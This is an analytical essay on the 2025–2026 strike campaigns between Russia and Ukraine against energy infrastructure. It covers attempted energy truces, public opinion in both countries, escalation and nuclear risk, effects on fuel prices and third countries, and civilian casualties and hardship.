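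Russia gave up very little during the few days of the pause. PRIO's *'Energy truce' could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal* points out that Russia usually followed a huge combined attack with five or six days of smaller ones, so the pause looked much like its normal routine. As the pause began, the Institute for the Study of War predicted that it would not be a real concession (reported in Stezhensky, 2026, *ISW warns Russia's energy truce could allow missile stockpiling*). It later found that Russian forces had switched to striking Ukrainian logistics and stockpiled missiles for a larger attack (reported in RBC-Ukraine, 2026). Ukraine gained a few days for repairs in freezing weather, but its damaged grid still suffered a major blackout during the pause.

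Russia's refusals later in 2026 are stronger evidence of its priorities, because its refineries were in much worse condition by then. According to Reuters, Putin said in June that Ukraine had offered to limit fighting to the four regions and halt long-range strikes on both sides, and that he had rejected the offer. In early September the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner took a proposal to Moscow for a truce covering either all air strikes or only those on energy, and Russia opposed it. Russia stopped attacking Kyiv for three days while the envoys were in the region, but Aris reports that it hit the city again within hours of their departure, killing two people.

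Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said on 10 September that Ukraine wanted a truce only in the area that was its "Achilles' heel" (Fornusek, *Kremlin calls energy sector Ukraine's 'Achilles' heel' as it dismisses aerial truce*). He may have been bluffing, since a government under economic strain has good reason to hide it. But Russia turned down relief from the strikes in June and September, and each refusal exposed its refineries to months of further attacks. It probably did think it was winning this exchange, or would be by midwinter.

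### Trump's announcement of 11 October

Unlike with the earlier pauses, neither side confirmed agreeing to Trump's "energy ceasefire". Zelensky learned of it from media reports. Kyiv said it would support a truce, but according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine backs Trump’s energy ‘ceasefire’. But is Russia on board?* (2026), Moscow's silence cast doubt on the whole idea. Russia hit a power plant in Kharkiv shortly after the announcement.

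It was also unclear which targets Trump wanted the two sides to stop hitting. A White House official told Axios that the announcement covered only refineries and that a truce for the grid might come later. Zelensky replied that Ukraine had just one refinery, which Russia had badly damaged long before (Fornusek 2026, *'We have one refinery'*). A refinery-only truce would therefore have mainly protected Russia. Zelensky said he would stop hitting Russian refineries only if Russia stopped hitting Ukraine's power grid.

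Ukraine seems to have held its fire for a few days, though Moscow disputes this. By 12 October Zelensky was saying that Russia was evidently unwilling to accept a truce (CBS News, *Ukraine's Zelenskyy says it's "increasingly evident that Russia is unwilling to accept"*, 2026), and from 15 October Ukraine hit refineries again.

Cook attributes Trump's interest to American fuel prices, which had soared since the start of the war with Iran and mattered in the November midterm elections. Trump pressed Ukraine to stop the refinery strikes and suggested that Ukrainians replace Zelensky if they wanted the war to end. The strikes therefore created pressure on Kyiv to make a deal. Steptoe had warned in August of such a split between Ukraine and its backers. It is a serious weakness in coercion by refinery strikes, because Ukraine needs American intelligence and air defence missiles more than Russia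 needs any one refinery.

### What would make a truce hold

Each side should accept a truce if it values relief from the enemy's strikes more than the strikes it would have to give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refinery strikes do Russia 30 units of harm a month, and that Russia values its own attacks on Ukraine's grid at 10 units a month in summer and 50 in winter. It would accept a truce in spring and refuse one in December. This matches what Russia did in March and December 2025.

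It doesn't explain why Russia refused in June 2026, at the start of summer. Russia may have refused because the June offer covered all long-range strikes, so it would also have had to stop hitting arms factories and ports. Moscow may also have been thinking about the coming winter already. A Ukrainian official quoted by Aris said that Putin "still hopes to break us this winter". If so, spring 2027 will be a better test of the refinery campaign's bargaining value than any month of 2026, because if the Ukrainian grid survives the winter, Russia will have less to gain from attacking it and more reason to trade.

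Distrust is another obstacle to a truce. *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* (Atalan, CSIS, 2026) proposes a truce with three parts: a narrow list of protected targets, independent verification by satellite, and graduated responses to violations. A list would have prevented the arguments in January over whether the pause covered only Kyiv, and in October over whether it covered the grid. Kyiv Post's *Abu Dhabi Talks Conclude With Plans for Next Round* names the lack of a monitoring mechanism as one reason an earlier deal failed. Graduated responses would let one side answer a single stray drone without ending the agreement.

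Satellites can show a burning refinery or a wrecked turbine hall, but they can't easily show whether a city lost power because of a new strike or because damaged equipment failed, as it did during the January pause. Nor can satellites stop Russia from stockpiling missiles. Kyiv also has reason to be cautious, because Russia can repair its refineries once the strikes stop. Radio Svoboda reported that Kyiv wanted guarantees before giving up this leverage. CSIS argued that a truce before winter would serve both sides, but verification won't help while Moscow believes it gains more from fighting.

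Even a truce that held would not be a concession on war aims. Each side would give up only what the other did, and Russia could keep demanding the Donbas while its refineries recovered. By Pape's test, this would not count as successful coercion over the war. The truce could even prolong the war by making it easier for both sides to bear.

### Ukrainian opinion

Russia's strikes on the grid work as punishment only if they make Ukrainians, or their leaders, more willing to accept Russian terms. Since 2022, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked respondents to choose between the same two statements. One is that Ukraine may give up some territory to achieve peace as soon as possible and keep its independence. The other is that it should give up none under any circumstances, even if the war lasts longer and threatens its independence.

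| KIIS poll | No territory under any circumstances, % | May give up some territory, % |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 82 | 10 |
| December 2023 | 74 | 19 |
| February 2024 | 65 | 26 |
| May 2024 | 55 | 32 |
| December 2024 | 51 | 38 |
| May–June 2025 | 52 | 38 |

Ukrainian opposition to concessions fell by 19 percentage points between December 2023 and May 2024. Russia began attacking Ukraine's power stations heavily in March, and the strikes may have contributed. But almost half of the fall came before then, and Ukraine also lost the town of Avdiivka during this period, while Congress was holding up American aid. Over the following year Russia launched far more drones, but opinion changed very little.

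Answers also depend on what people think they would give up. In a KIIS poll from late November to mid-December 2025, 72 per cent were willing to accept a deal that froze the front line and included security guarantees. But 75 per cent called a plan completely unacceptable if it required withdrawal from the Donbas and limits on the army without firm guarantees. In January 2026, when the grid was in its worst state of that winter, KIIS asked about handing over all of the Donbas in return for Western guarantees. About two in five would accept this, and just over half rejected it outright.

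KIIS interviews people by telephone in areas the government controls, so it misses those under occupation and the millions who have gone abroad. Some respondents may also hesitate to sound defeatist to a stranger. Still, the polls don't show the grid campaign producing a majority for Russia's terms, though a large minority might accept them in exchange for guarantees. Russia opposes the guarantees Western governments have proposed.

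### Does bombing rally Russians behind Putin?

Sceptics of punishment expect people to turn against whoever is bombing them. The best-known rally of this war, however, came from Russia's invasion of Ukraine rather than from Ukrainian strikes. Putin's approval in polls by the Levada Center, Russia's main independent pollster, rose from 71 per cent in February 2022 to 83 per cent in March, then stayed above 80 per cent for most of the next three years. Approval that high has little room to rise, so the absence of a second jump doesn't tell us much about whether the strikes also rallied Russians.

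Levada also asks whether Russia should continue its military action or begin peace talks. In September 2022, 44 per cent wanted to continue and 48 per cent wanted talks. By August 2025 the figures were 27 and 66 per cent. Support for fighting on fell as the drones reached further into Russia, which suggests that the strikes did not mainly produce anger and resolve. But the decline began before the refinery campaign became serious, and once Trump and Putin were negotiating, people could also favour talks while supporting the government.

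People can want talks without wanting to concede. In Levada's polls of 2024 and 2025, only about one in five Russians thought Russia should make concessions to Ukraine. In October 2023, Levada asked people whether they would support Putin if he decided to end the conflict that week. About 70 per cent said yes, but only about a third did when the decision included returning the annexed territories.

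The fuel crisis of 2026 brought more discontent. The Soufan Center found that support for the war fell as shortages grew, while support for Putin did not clearly fall. This counts against both a strong rally around the flag and a coming revolt. But national polls can't separate the effect of petrol queues from the effects of casualties, taxes or disappointment with the talks. A better test would compare regions that ran short of fuel with similar regions that did not, before and after the shortage.

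All Russian polls should be read with caution. Levada mostly interviews people in their homes, the state has labelled it a "foreign agent", and Russians can go to prison for criticising the war. People who agree to answer may also be more loyal than those who don't. Changes in answers over time are harder to attribute to fear, because the penalties have not become lighter.

Even an accurate poll might not predict what the Kremlin will do, because Putin depends less on ordinary voters than a leader who can lose an election. He controls the media, the courts and who may stand for office, so he mainly has to keep the support of the security services and a small group of officials and business owners. They can often protect themselves from shortages, and any who wanted to oppose the war would have to find allies without being caught. Germans who opposed the war in 1944 faced the same problem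 under much harsher repression.

Public opinion affects Putin slightly. His approval fell to 77 per cent after he ordered mobilisation in September 2022, and he has since relied on large payments to recruit volunteers. Polls suggest that he could stop at the current front line without much public opposition. So Russian opinion leaves him free to continue the war or end it. Zelensky has less freedom, because Ukraine's constitution forbids ceding territory and he would need other politicians and the public to accept any change to that rule.

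### The army, sanctions and money

When Russian leaders explain why Ukraine should accept their terms, they talk more about the fighting at the front than about Ukraine's power grid. After the envoys' visit in September, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov spoke of the army's successes and said it would achieve its objectives. Putin's argument about the last 10 per cent of Donetsk depends on the army's ability to take that land. Moscow may therefore resist economic pressure as long as it expects to gain the land by fighting, as Pape's theory predicts.

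Offering sanctions relief has not changed this either. A Ukrainian official summarised the envoys' September message to Putin as an offer to lift sanctions and release Russian assets if he ended the war. If that is accurate, Putin turned down a larger economic reward than a halt to refinery strikes. He might still consider the two together, but Ukraine can offer only the halt to strikes.

Russia's finances could matter more in time. CSIS (September 2025) estimated that Russia could sustain the war for at least two to three more years, helped by low debt, energy revenue and support from China, Iran and North Korea. High oil prices have since given it more money. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Putin had been willing to make a deal until the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Peskov called this "fiction", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kremlin says no progress on territorial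 issue but claims Russia is open* (2026). If the report was right, it is better evidence for the effect of low oil prices than of drones, because in the last months before that attack Russian oil revenue was very low while refineries were processing over 5 million barrels a day.

American pressure has clearly changed Ukraine's position, and may have influenced the negotiating agenda more than either side's bombing. The 28-point plan that Washington gave Kyiv in November 2025 would have allowed Ukraine an army of 600,000. Russia had wanted a limit of 85,000 in the 2022 draft, which CSIS's *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine* compares with the American plan. But Moscow never accepted the American plan in full, and the higher limit reflects the size of the army Ukraine had built by then.

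### The talks in December 2026

Trilateral talks in Abu Dhabi in February ended with a prisoner exchange and no progress on land (Aris, 2026, *Ukraine, Russia peace deal talks in Abu Dhabi end in stalemate*). The war with Iran then interrupted the talks. On 12 October Reuters reported that Putin would return to negotiations only once Russia held the rest of the Donbas, according to RBC-Ukraine. Russian negotiators met the Ukrainians in Abu Dhabi on 10 November, though Russia still did not hold it. Either the report was wrong or Putin had dropped control of the Donbas as a condition for talks, but not for peace. In late October he had told the leaders of Finland and Norway that Russia would not give up its aim of taking the whole region, according to 24 Kanal.

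The November talks produced another prisoner exchange. On 2 December Kushner said negotiators were making "very, very positive progress" on security guarantees, but a day later Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NATO diplomats that Russia was not serious about peace, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Hyatt (2026), in *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*. Trump described Zelensky's readiness to stop on the current front line as progress, though it had long been Ukraine's position. Zelensky still refused legal recognition of Russian rule over occupied land, according to UNN. In early December Peskov said there was no firm agreement to hold another round of three-way talks before the New Year, RIA Novosti reported.

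## Do the strikes widen the war?

By early December 2026 the strikes had intensified the air war and harmed countries outside it, but Russia had not used a nuclear weapon and no other country had joined the fighting against Russia. A war can escalate through heavier retaliation of the same kind, new weapons or nuclear threats, and the involvement of other states. So far the involvement of other states has caused Ukraine the most trouble, because the loss of Russian diesel helped raise American fuel prices and Washington pressed Kyiv to stop the strikes.

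### Retaliation in kind

Both governments regularly call their attacks retaliation, and in November 2026 each had grounds to do so. Russian ballistic missiles hit two bridges in Kyiv, and Ukraine attacked the Kerch Bridge shortly afterwards (Hyatt, 2026, *Ukrainian forces reportedly strike Crimean Bridge after Russian missiles hit Kyiv bridges*). Putin vowed revenge. On 20 November Russia damaged three Kyiv bridges in an attack that killed at least nine people (Fenbert, 2026, *3 Kyiv bridges struck in massive Russian aerial assault on Ukraine*).

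But Ukraine can't have planned its attack in the few hours after the missiles hit Kyiv. PBS News' *'The symbol of the occupation'* (2026) describes a weeks-long effort to wear down Russian air defences first. Russia had also been attacking bridges over the Dnipro for weeks, according to Zoria's *Russia targeted bridges across the Dnipro for weeks* (2026). Bridges carry supplies to the front, so each side had reason to hit them whatever the other did. Putin's anger may still have affected the date and size of the attack on 20 November.

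The same problem arises with earlier attacks. The table's 2025 figures come from Ukrainian air force reports, and the news agency AFP added up the monthly totals.

| Period | What Ukraine hit | What Russia did next | Other reasons for Russia's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Four bomber bases, on 1 June | Launched 407 drones and 45 missiles on 6 June, then 479 drones on 9 June | Its attacks were already growing: it had launched 472 drones the night before the base attack |
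| August 2025 | Refineries, in a new wave of attacks | Launched about 4,100 drones, down from 6,300 in July | Putin was preparing to meet Trump in Alaska |
| June–July 2026 | The Moscow and Omsk refineries | Increased jet-drone launches from 350 to 1,500 a month | Ukraine's interceptors were stopping the slower drones |
| November 2026 | The Kerch Bridge | Hit three bridges in Kyiv | It had been attacking bridges for weeks |

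Ukrainian strikes and huge Russian attacks are both frequent, so one will often follow the other by chance. Russia's huge attacks have tended to come six or seven days apart, so nearly half the time one will fall in the three days after a randomly chosen date. A convincing test would compare Russian attacks after Ukrainian strikes with Russian attacks in periods without them, but Ukraine now strikes so often that there are few such periods.

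Russia does not appear to have matched Ukraine's increase in strikes. Steptoe counts 194 successful Ukrainian strikes on Russian energy targets in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as a year earlier. Russia launched about 5,000 drones a month in that half-year, no more than in the second half of 2025. It may already have been launching most of the drones it built. If so, it could retaliate by choosing different targets but could not quickly launch many more drones, and most of its attacks would have happened even if Ukraine had not struck the refineries.

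### New weapons and nuclear threats

Russia's clearest use of a new weapon in response to strikes on its territory came in November 2024. Days after Ukraine began firing American and British missiles into Russia, Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, at the city of Dnipro, and Putin called it a response. In January 2026 Russia fired another at the Lviv region, citing a Ukrainian drone attack on one of Putin's residences that Kyiv said had never happened. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but neither of these missiles did.

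Russia has loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig 2026) traces the change through three documents. The 2014 military doctrine allowed nuclear use in response to a nuclear attack, or to conventional aggression that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. A 2020 policy described more specific situations but, in Podvig's reading, still required a threat to the state's existence. In November 2024, Russia lowered the conventional threshold to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The Institute for the Study of War notes that the revised policy also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that a large number of aircraft, missiles or drones are crossing its border.

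The clause on drones, read literally, describes many nights of this war. The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine strikes Crimea bridge as Russia reports record drone attack* says Russia reported shooting down a record 1,441 drones on the second day of the Kerch Bridge attacks. The policy also covers attacks on military sites that Russia needs for a nuclear response, which could include the June 2025 attack on its bombers. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near four air bases. Ukraine said they hit more than 40 aircraft, about a third of the planes that carry Russia's cruise missiles. American officials thought the number was probably about 20. Some of the bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones, as it did after the strikes on the Moscow and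 Omsk refineries.

Russian officials have kept issuing warnings. On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike. He also said Russia weighs whether a response would be proportionate to the damage (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*), and that it had seen no "direct necessity" for nuclear weapons so far. The trigger he named was a Western transfer of nuclear weapons to Kyiv, rather than attacks on refineries (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Оглашено условие нанесения ядерного удара России по Украине*).

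The Institute for the Study of War thinks such threats are meant to make Western governments stop Ukraine's strikes. That is plausible, but not every Russian warning concerns the strikes. In September Russia had reportedly warned NATO that it might use nuclear weapons to defend Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, saw no imminent threat to the alliance (Hürriyet Daily News, *NATO tells Russia to stop nuclear threats, Rutte says*, 2026). A day later Putin said the world had to ensure that nobody ever used weapons of mass destruction (The Moscow Times, *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment*, 2026).

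### Why small attacks may never cross a line

Schelling observed that a country can often get past a threat by taking steps too small to justify carrying it out. Ukraine's campaign grew this way, with its reach increasing from 400–600 kilometres to more than 2,500, according to CEPA. After 194 hits on energy sites in six months, Moscow would have struggled to explain why the 195th justified a nuclear response. A single missile that destroyed a third of Russia's refining in one night would have given Moscow a much starker choice, even if the total damage were the same.

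Russia has other reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Podvig argues that Russia can't credibly call the war a threat to its existence when it could end the danger by withdrawing its troops. China and India spoke publicly against nuclear use in 2022, and Russia needs both to keep buying its oil. A nuclear strike might not stop the drones, since Ukraine can build them in many small workshops.

None of this rules out nuclear use later. Suppose each of Ukraine's ten gravest attacks had carried a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear response. The chance of no nuclear response to any of them would still have been about 82 per cent (0.98^10). The lack of one so far is therefore good evidence against a high risk per attack but weak evidence against a small one. The Institute for the Study of War concludes that years of Ukrainian strikes have not made nuclear use more likely, which is a stronger claim than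 this record can support.

Future attacks may also differ from past ones, which have not yet cut deeply into Russia's oil income or immobilised its army. Steptoe warns that if the Kremlin ran short of foreign currency, it might negotiate, but it might also see a threat to its survival and escalate dramatically. This makes coercion difficult, because damage severe enough to make Russia's leaders concede may also make them take much bigger risks. PBS News' *Senior NATO commander warns Putin is becoming more cavalier* (2026) reports that one of the alliance's top officers already considers Putin more open to risk.

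### American fuel prices

In 2024 the Biden administration urged Ukraine to stop hitting Russian energy sites. It feared Russian retaliation and higher oil prices in an election year, according to CEPA. The Trump administration at first supported such strikes, and the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the United States had been giving Ukraine intelligence for them for months. At the NATO summit in July 2026 Trump called the strikes an escalation, but one that "could help lead to an end" of the war. UNN attributes the same view to Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

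That same week, Russia banned diesel exports to protect its own supply. Steptoe cites shipping data showing that Russia had exported 535,000 barrels of diesel a day in July 2025, about a tenth of world exports, and only 187,000 a day in the first week of July 2026. The lost 348,000 barrels were little more than 1 per cent of the roughly 28 million that the world uses each day. But hauliers and farmers can't easily use less diesel, so a small shortage can raise the price a lot:

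percentage rise in price ≈ percentage of supply lost ÷ responsiveness of demand

If a 10 per cent rise in price reduces demand by 1 per cent, losing 1.2 per cent of supply raises the price by about 12 per cent. This estimate is rough because refineries elsewhere can process some of the crude that Russia no longer refines. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised prices much more, but Washington could put pressure on Kyiv more easily than it could reopen the strait.

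On 13 September Trump said that Zelensky "has to stop knocking out diesel fuel in Russia", according to CBS News' *Trump calls on Ukraine to stop targeting Russian refineries* (2026). Nine days later American diesel reached a record $6.52 a gallon. On 9 October, less than four weeks before the midterm elections, Trump announced that Russia would supply diesel to American and world markets. He said it would deliver more than 300,000 tons immediately, 500,000 in November, 1 million after that and another 3 million later. The last amount depended on the condition of Russia's refineries, according to Meduza's *Trump says he reached a deal with Putin to supply Russian diesel* (2026). The US Treasury issued a licence allowing Russian diesel sales until 7 April 2027.

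The agreement reversed American policy, since Trump had signed a law in September aimed at cutting Russia's oil and gas income. Zelensky called the deal "a weak decision by strong partners", according to AsiaOne's *Trump strikes deal with Putin to get diesel* (2026). European officials and some Republicans also objected, as Raufoglu reports in *Trump Defends Russian Diesel Deal Despite Backlash*. The Kremlin denied any direct link between the deal and its position on Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says contacts continue on possible Ukraine energy truce, no progress yet* (2026).

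The deal could do little for American drivers. The initial 300,000 tons is about 2.2 million barrels, less than the United States uses in a day. In *Kremlin relishes in U.S.-Russia diesel deal and Trump's criticism of Zelenskyy* (2026), PBS News judged that the exports were unlikely to move prices much but would help Moscow pay for the war.

Russia may not have the fuel to supply the four amounts, which total about 4.8 million tons. Even at the height of its October recovery, Russia had a surplus of only about 30,000 to 50,000 tons a day, so supplying the total would have taken the whole surplus for three to five months. Ukraine's November strikes probably eliminated that surplus. Each successful strike on a large refinery now also destroys fuel that Trump has promised to American voters, which gives Washington a new reason to press Kyiv.

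Ukraine has mostly resisted pressure to stop the strikes. A senior official told the Financial Times on the day of the deal that they would continue, according to NV's *Ukraine says it will keep attacking Russian refineries despite Trump-Putin diesel deal* (2026), and they have, apart from a few days around Trump's October truce announcement. The strikes made diesel scarce, which helped Russia obtain an exemption from sanctions. So far the shortage has changed American policy towards Russia more than it has changed Ukraine's choice of targets.

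### Kazakhstan's oil

Kazakhstan is not at war, but it sends most of its oil exports by pipeline to a terminal near Novorossiysk, on Russia's Black Sea coast. American companies own part of the pipeline. In November 2025 Ukrainian sea drones wrecked one of the terminal's three mooring points, where tankers load. Kazakhstan protested, and Ukraine replied that it had not aimed the attack at Kazakhstan. After more strikes in late July 2026, Kazakhstan halted about two-thirds of its oil exports, according to Steptoe.

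This also hurt countries that support Ukraine. European refineries had turned to Kazakh crude to replace Russian oil, and up to 60 per cent of Romania's crude comes from Kazakhstan. Novorossiysk had recently been shipping 1.42 million barrels of Kazakh oil a day to Europe, several times the amount of diesel that Russia had stopped exporting. Ukraine gains little from stopping these shipments, because Kazakhstan loses most of the income.

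Strikes on Russian grain ships can harm poorer countries in the same way. On 10 July Ukraine attacked 13 vessels in the Sea of Azov and effectively closed the Kerch Strait, which normally carries up to 35 per cent of Russia's wheat exports. Most of that wheat goes to Africa and the Middle East. Steptoe estimates that Russia could lose up to 6.5 million tons of export capacity in 2026, worth about $1.5 billion. Buyers can look elsewhere, but they may have to pay more.

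### Stray drones and missing pilots

Drones can also draw other states into the war by entering their airspace. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Three more Russian weapons fell in Poland on 20 November 2026, but Polish experts identified them as Kh-101 cruise missiles, not drones, according to Meduza's *All three ‘flying objects’ that fell in Poland* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia had sent them deliberately, on a day when Ukraine's European supporters were holding exercises nearby. NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026) also reports the institute's warning that NATO could come to tolerate larger incursions. Gradual escalation is therefore a danger for NATO as well as for Russia.

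AI guidance could reduce accidents by keeping jammed drones on course. It would also make it harder to believe a claim that a drone had strayed by accident.

Losing a drone seems to provoke less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through a crisis in which an enemy shot down one of their aircraft. Groups that lost a drone responded with less force than groups that lost a crewed plane. This fits what happened in 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said would have killed about 150 people, because he thought it was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

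This helps to explain why shooting down drones over Poland was fairly safe for NATO. But it has little bearing on attacks on refineries, because Ukraine expects to lose every one-way drone it launches, and Russia reacts to what the drone hits. Lin-Greenberg also found that people were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions. If a drone incident were half as likely to escalate as one involving crewed aircraft but happened four times as often, the total risk of escalation would double.

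Drones can be hard to trace. In March 2022 a Soviet-made drone flew across Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching it. The attack on the bomber bases could have caused similar confusion, because Ukraine hired Russian truck drivers who did not know they were carrying drones, and the trucks blew up afterwards. Ukraine claimed responsibility anyway. A state that wants a concession has to reveal itself, or its target won't know whose demands to meet. Anonymous attacks are therefore better suited to sabotage or provocation than to coercion.

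The drones that attacked the bombers cost $600 to $1,000 each and used free autopilot software. CSIS expects such weapons to spread to more states and armed groups. But autonomy was a small part of that operation. People steered the drones over Russia's mobile phone network, perhaps with some help from software that recognised weak points on the aircraft, and Ukraine spent more than 18 months preparing. An armed group could buy similar drones much more easily than it could repeat that preparation.

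## What civilians lose, and what the law allows

Russia's strikes kill several times as many civilians as Ukraine's, and in winter they leave millions short of power and heat. Ukraine's strikes have caused petrol queues, airport closures and oily smoke in Russia, and a smaller but rising number of deaths. The law of war allows attacks on refineries that fuel an army, but cutting off a city's heat in January or burning a retailer's warehouse is much harder to justify.

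### Deaths in Ukraine and Russia

The table compares civilian deaths in Ukraine and Russia. The UN's human rights monitors verify deaths in Ukraine before counting them. They have no access to Russia, so for deaths there they repeat what Russian authorities report. The figures for 2025 are from United Nations in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), those for early 2026 from United Nations in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026), and those for October from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

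| Period | Killed in Ukraine, all weapons | Killed in Ukraine, long-range missiles and drones | Killed in Russia, all weapons (Russian figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,514 | 682 | 253 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,396 | – | 250 |
| October 2026 | 372 | 177 | 59 |

In October about six civilians died in Ukraine for every one reported killed in Russia. Russia has roughly four times as many people as government-held Ukraine, so a civilian's risk of being killed was more than 20 times as high in Ukraine. The ratio has fallen from ten to one in 2025 because reported deaths have risen faster in Russia.

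The Russian column includes deaths from shelling and short-range drones near the border, so long-range drones killed fewer people than it shows. Russian officials also give inconsistent figures. By November 2025 a foreign ministry official was claiming nearly 400 deaths that year, according to The Moscow Times (2025). That higher figure may include occupied Ukrainian regions, which Moscow counts as Russian. Russian authorities reported another 90 deaths in those regions in October 2026, but the UN could verify only 12.

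Fighting killed 2,957 civilians in Ukraine in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Over three days in early December, Russian attacks on Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia killed at least 33 people, five of them at a Kyiv shopping centre, according to LB.ua. Not all of these deaths came from strikes on the economy. Glide bombs and short-range drones kill many people near the front, and some long-range weapons hit homes far from any power station.

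These totals also leave out people who died because they were cold or missed medical treatment. Such deaths are hard to count, because a frail person who dies in an unheated flat might have died that winter anyway.

### Winter without power

Russia attacked Ukrainian electricity sites at least 423 times and heating sites at least 74 times between October 2025 and March 2026, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026). In January, millions of people had electricity for only a few hours a day. Most Ukrainian city households are heated by pipes from a central plant, so damage to one plant can cut heat to thousands of buildings. United Nations in Ukraine's *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter are exposing Ukraine's civilians to* (2026) reports that repeated strikes on two plants in Kyiv cut heat to nearly 6,000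 buildings each time. The temperature fell below minus 20 degrees, and the city eventually gave up hope of reheating more than 1,100 of the buildings that winter.

A power cut in a tall building also stops the water pumps and the lifts, trapping people who can't use the stairs. Hospitals postponed procedures and many schools closed. An estimated 600,000 people left Kyiv after one January attack, according to DevelopmentAid's *WHO*. Doctors Without Borders' *Surviving the cold without electricity in Ukraine* (2026) describes hypothermia patients near the front, some of whom may have been living in homes that earlier strikes had damaged.

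In a December 2025 survey by the International Rescue Committee (2025), 60 per cent of households lacked enough heating and one in five families had health problems linked to cold rooms. An aid organisation may survey more people in need than a national pollster would, so these shares are probably too high for the whole country.

The same hardships returned in November 2026. *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor* (Harasym, 2026) reports answers from 170 Kyiv residents, a sample too small and self-selected to represent the city. Respondents described flats with electricity but no water, and power that came back briefly before going off for 12 hours or more.

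Blackouts deprive people of work as well as comfort, because a shop or workshop without a generator has to close. In September the EBRD (2026), a development bank that lends heavily in Ukraine, cut its forecast for the country's growth that year to 1.5 per cent as the attacks escalated. The war also slows growth by taking away workers and closing export routes, so damage to the grid is not the only cause.

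The latest joint assessment by the World Bank, the UN, the European Union and the Ukrainian government covers the war up to the end of 2025. United Nations in Ukraine's *World Bank, United Nations and the European Union issues Rapid Damage* gives three totals:

- $195.1 billion of damage to buildings, equipment and other assets.
- $666.7 billion of economic losses, such as lost business and disrupted public services.
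- $587.7 billion to recover and rebuild over ten years, almost three times Ukraine's annual output.

By then the war had damaged or destroyed 14 per cent of the country's housing, affecting more than three million households, according to UNDP's *Updated Ukraine Recovery and Reconstruction Needs Assessment Released* (2026). All these figures include damage from ground fighting as well as air strikes, and exclude everything Russia has destroyed in 2026. The partners began a new assessment only in November, according to Minregion's *Стартувала RDNA6* (2026).

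### Queues, airports and oily rain

By late June 2026, more than half of Russia's regions had some form of petrol rationing, according to ABC News' *Ukrainian drone attacks on oil refineries plunge Russia into a summer fuel* (2026). Drivers queued for hours, and the mayor of Irkutsk in Siberia ordered portable toilets for them. Rosneft, the state oil company, limited its customers in the Irkutsk region to 50 litres a day, according to Fortune's *Ukraine’s drone attacks hit more Russian refineries and create fuel shortages* (2026). In occupied Crimea, petrol sales to civilians stopped entirely for a time. Drivers also complained about prices, but subsidies hold these down, so much of the shortage shows up as queues and empty pumps.

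The shortage came as farmers were preparing for the harvest. Tractors and combines run mostly on diesel, and Russia still made more diesel than it needed that summer, so food supplies were in less danger than one might infer from the petrol queues. Remote regions are more vulnerable to shortages because fuel has to travel a long way to reach them and people there have few other ways to get around.

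Drone alerts disrupt daily life even in places that are not hit. Russia closed four airports near Moscow after the June strikes on the city's refinery. Since 2025, regional authorities have switched off mobile internet during alerts because a drone can use the phone network for guidance. The Russian monitoring project Na Svyazi counted more than 2,000 such shutdowns in July 2025. People lose card payments, taxi apps and maps, sometimes for days. Ukraine's drones are only partly responsible, because the Russian government chooses these shutdowns and also uses internet controls for political purposes.

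This is real hardship, but few Russians have lost heat in midwinter because of the strikes. The main exception is the Belgorod region on the border, where a Ukrainian strike on a power plant cut power and heating. In November 2025 the Public International Law and Policy Group (2025) defended Ukraine's campaign partly on the grounds that it spared civilian power plants and home heating, but that defence no longer covers everything Ukraine does.

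Fires at oil sites pollute the air, soil and groundwater. On 18 June, greasy black droplets fell on Moscow after a refinery fire. *In oil wars, the environment and public health lose* (Simonov, 2026) points out that Russia has been destroying Ukrainian oil sites since 2022, and that Russian media began to acknowledge such pollution only when it reached Russia. Savytskyi accepts that the fires do harm but considers Russia's oil extraction the greater threat, and wants the oil left in the ground. So far the drones have done little to reduce extraction, because Russia exports much of the crude it can't refine.

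### Does precision spare civilians?

In the year to July 1941, German bombers killed about sixty times as many people in Britain as Russia's long-range weapons killed in Ukraine in 2025. Yet British cities usually recovered quickly, while Ukraine has lost most of its capacity to generate electricity.

The V-1, Germany's pilotless bomb, is a closer comparison. It killed about 0.7 people per tonne of explosive launched. If Russia's drones in 2025 carried 50 kilograms of explosive each and its missiles 500, Russia launched about 3,750 tonnes that year and killed about 0.2 people per tonne. Accuracy can't explain all of the difference, because Ukraine stops a larger share of what Russia fires and many of the drones are decoys with no explosive.

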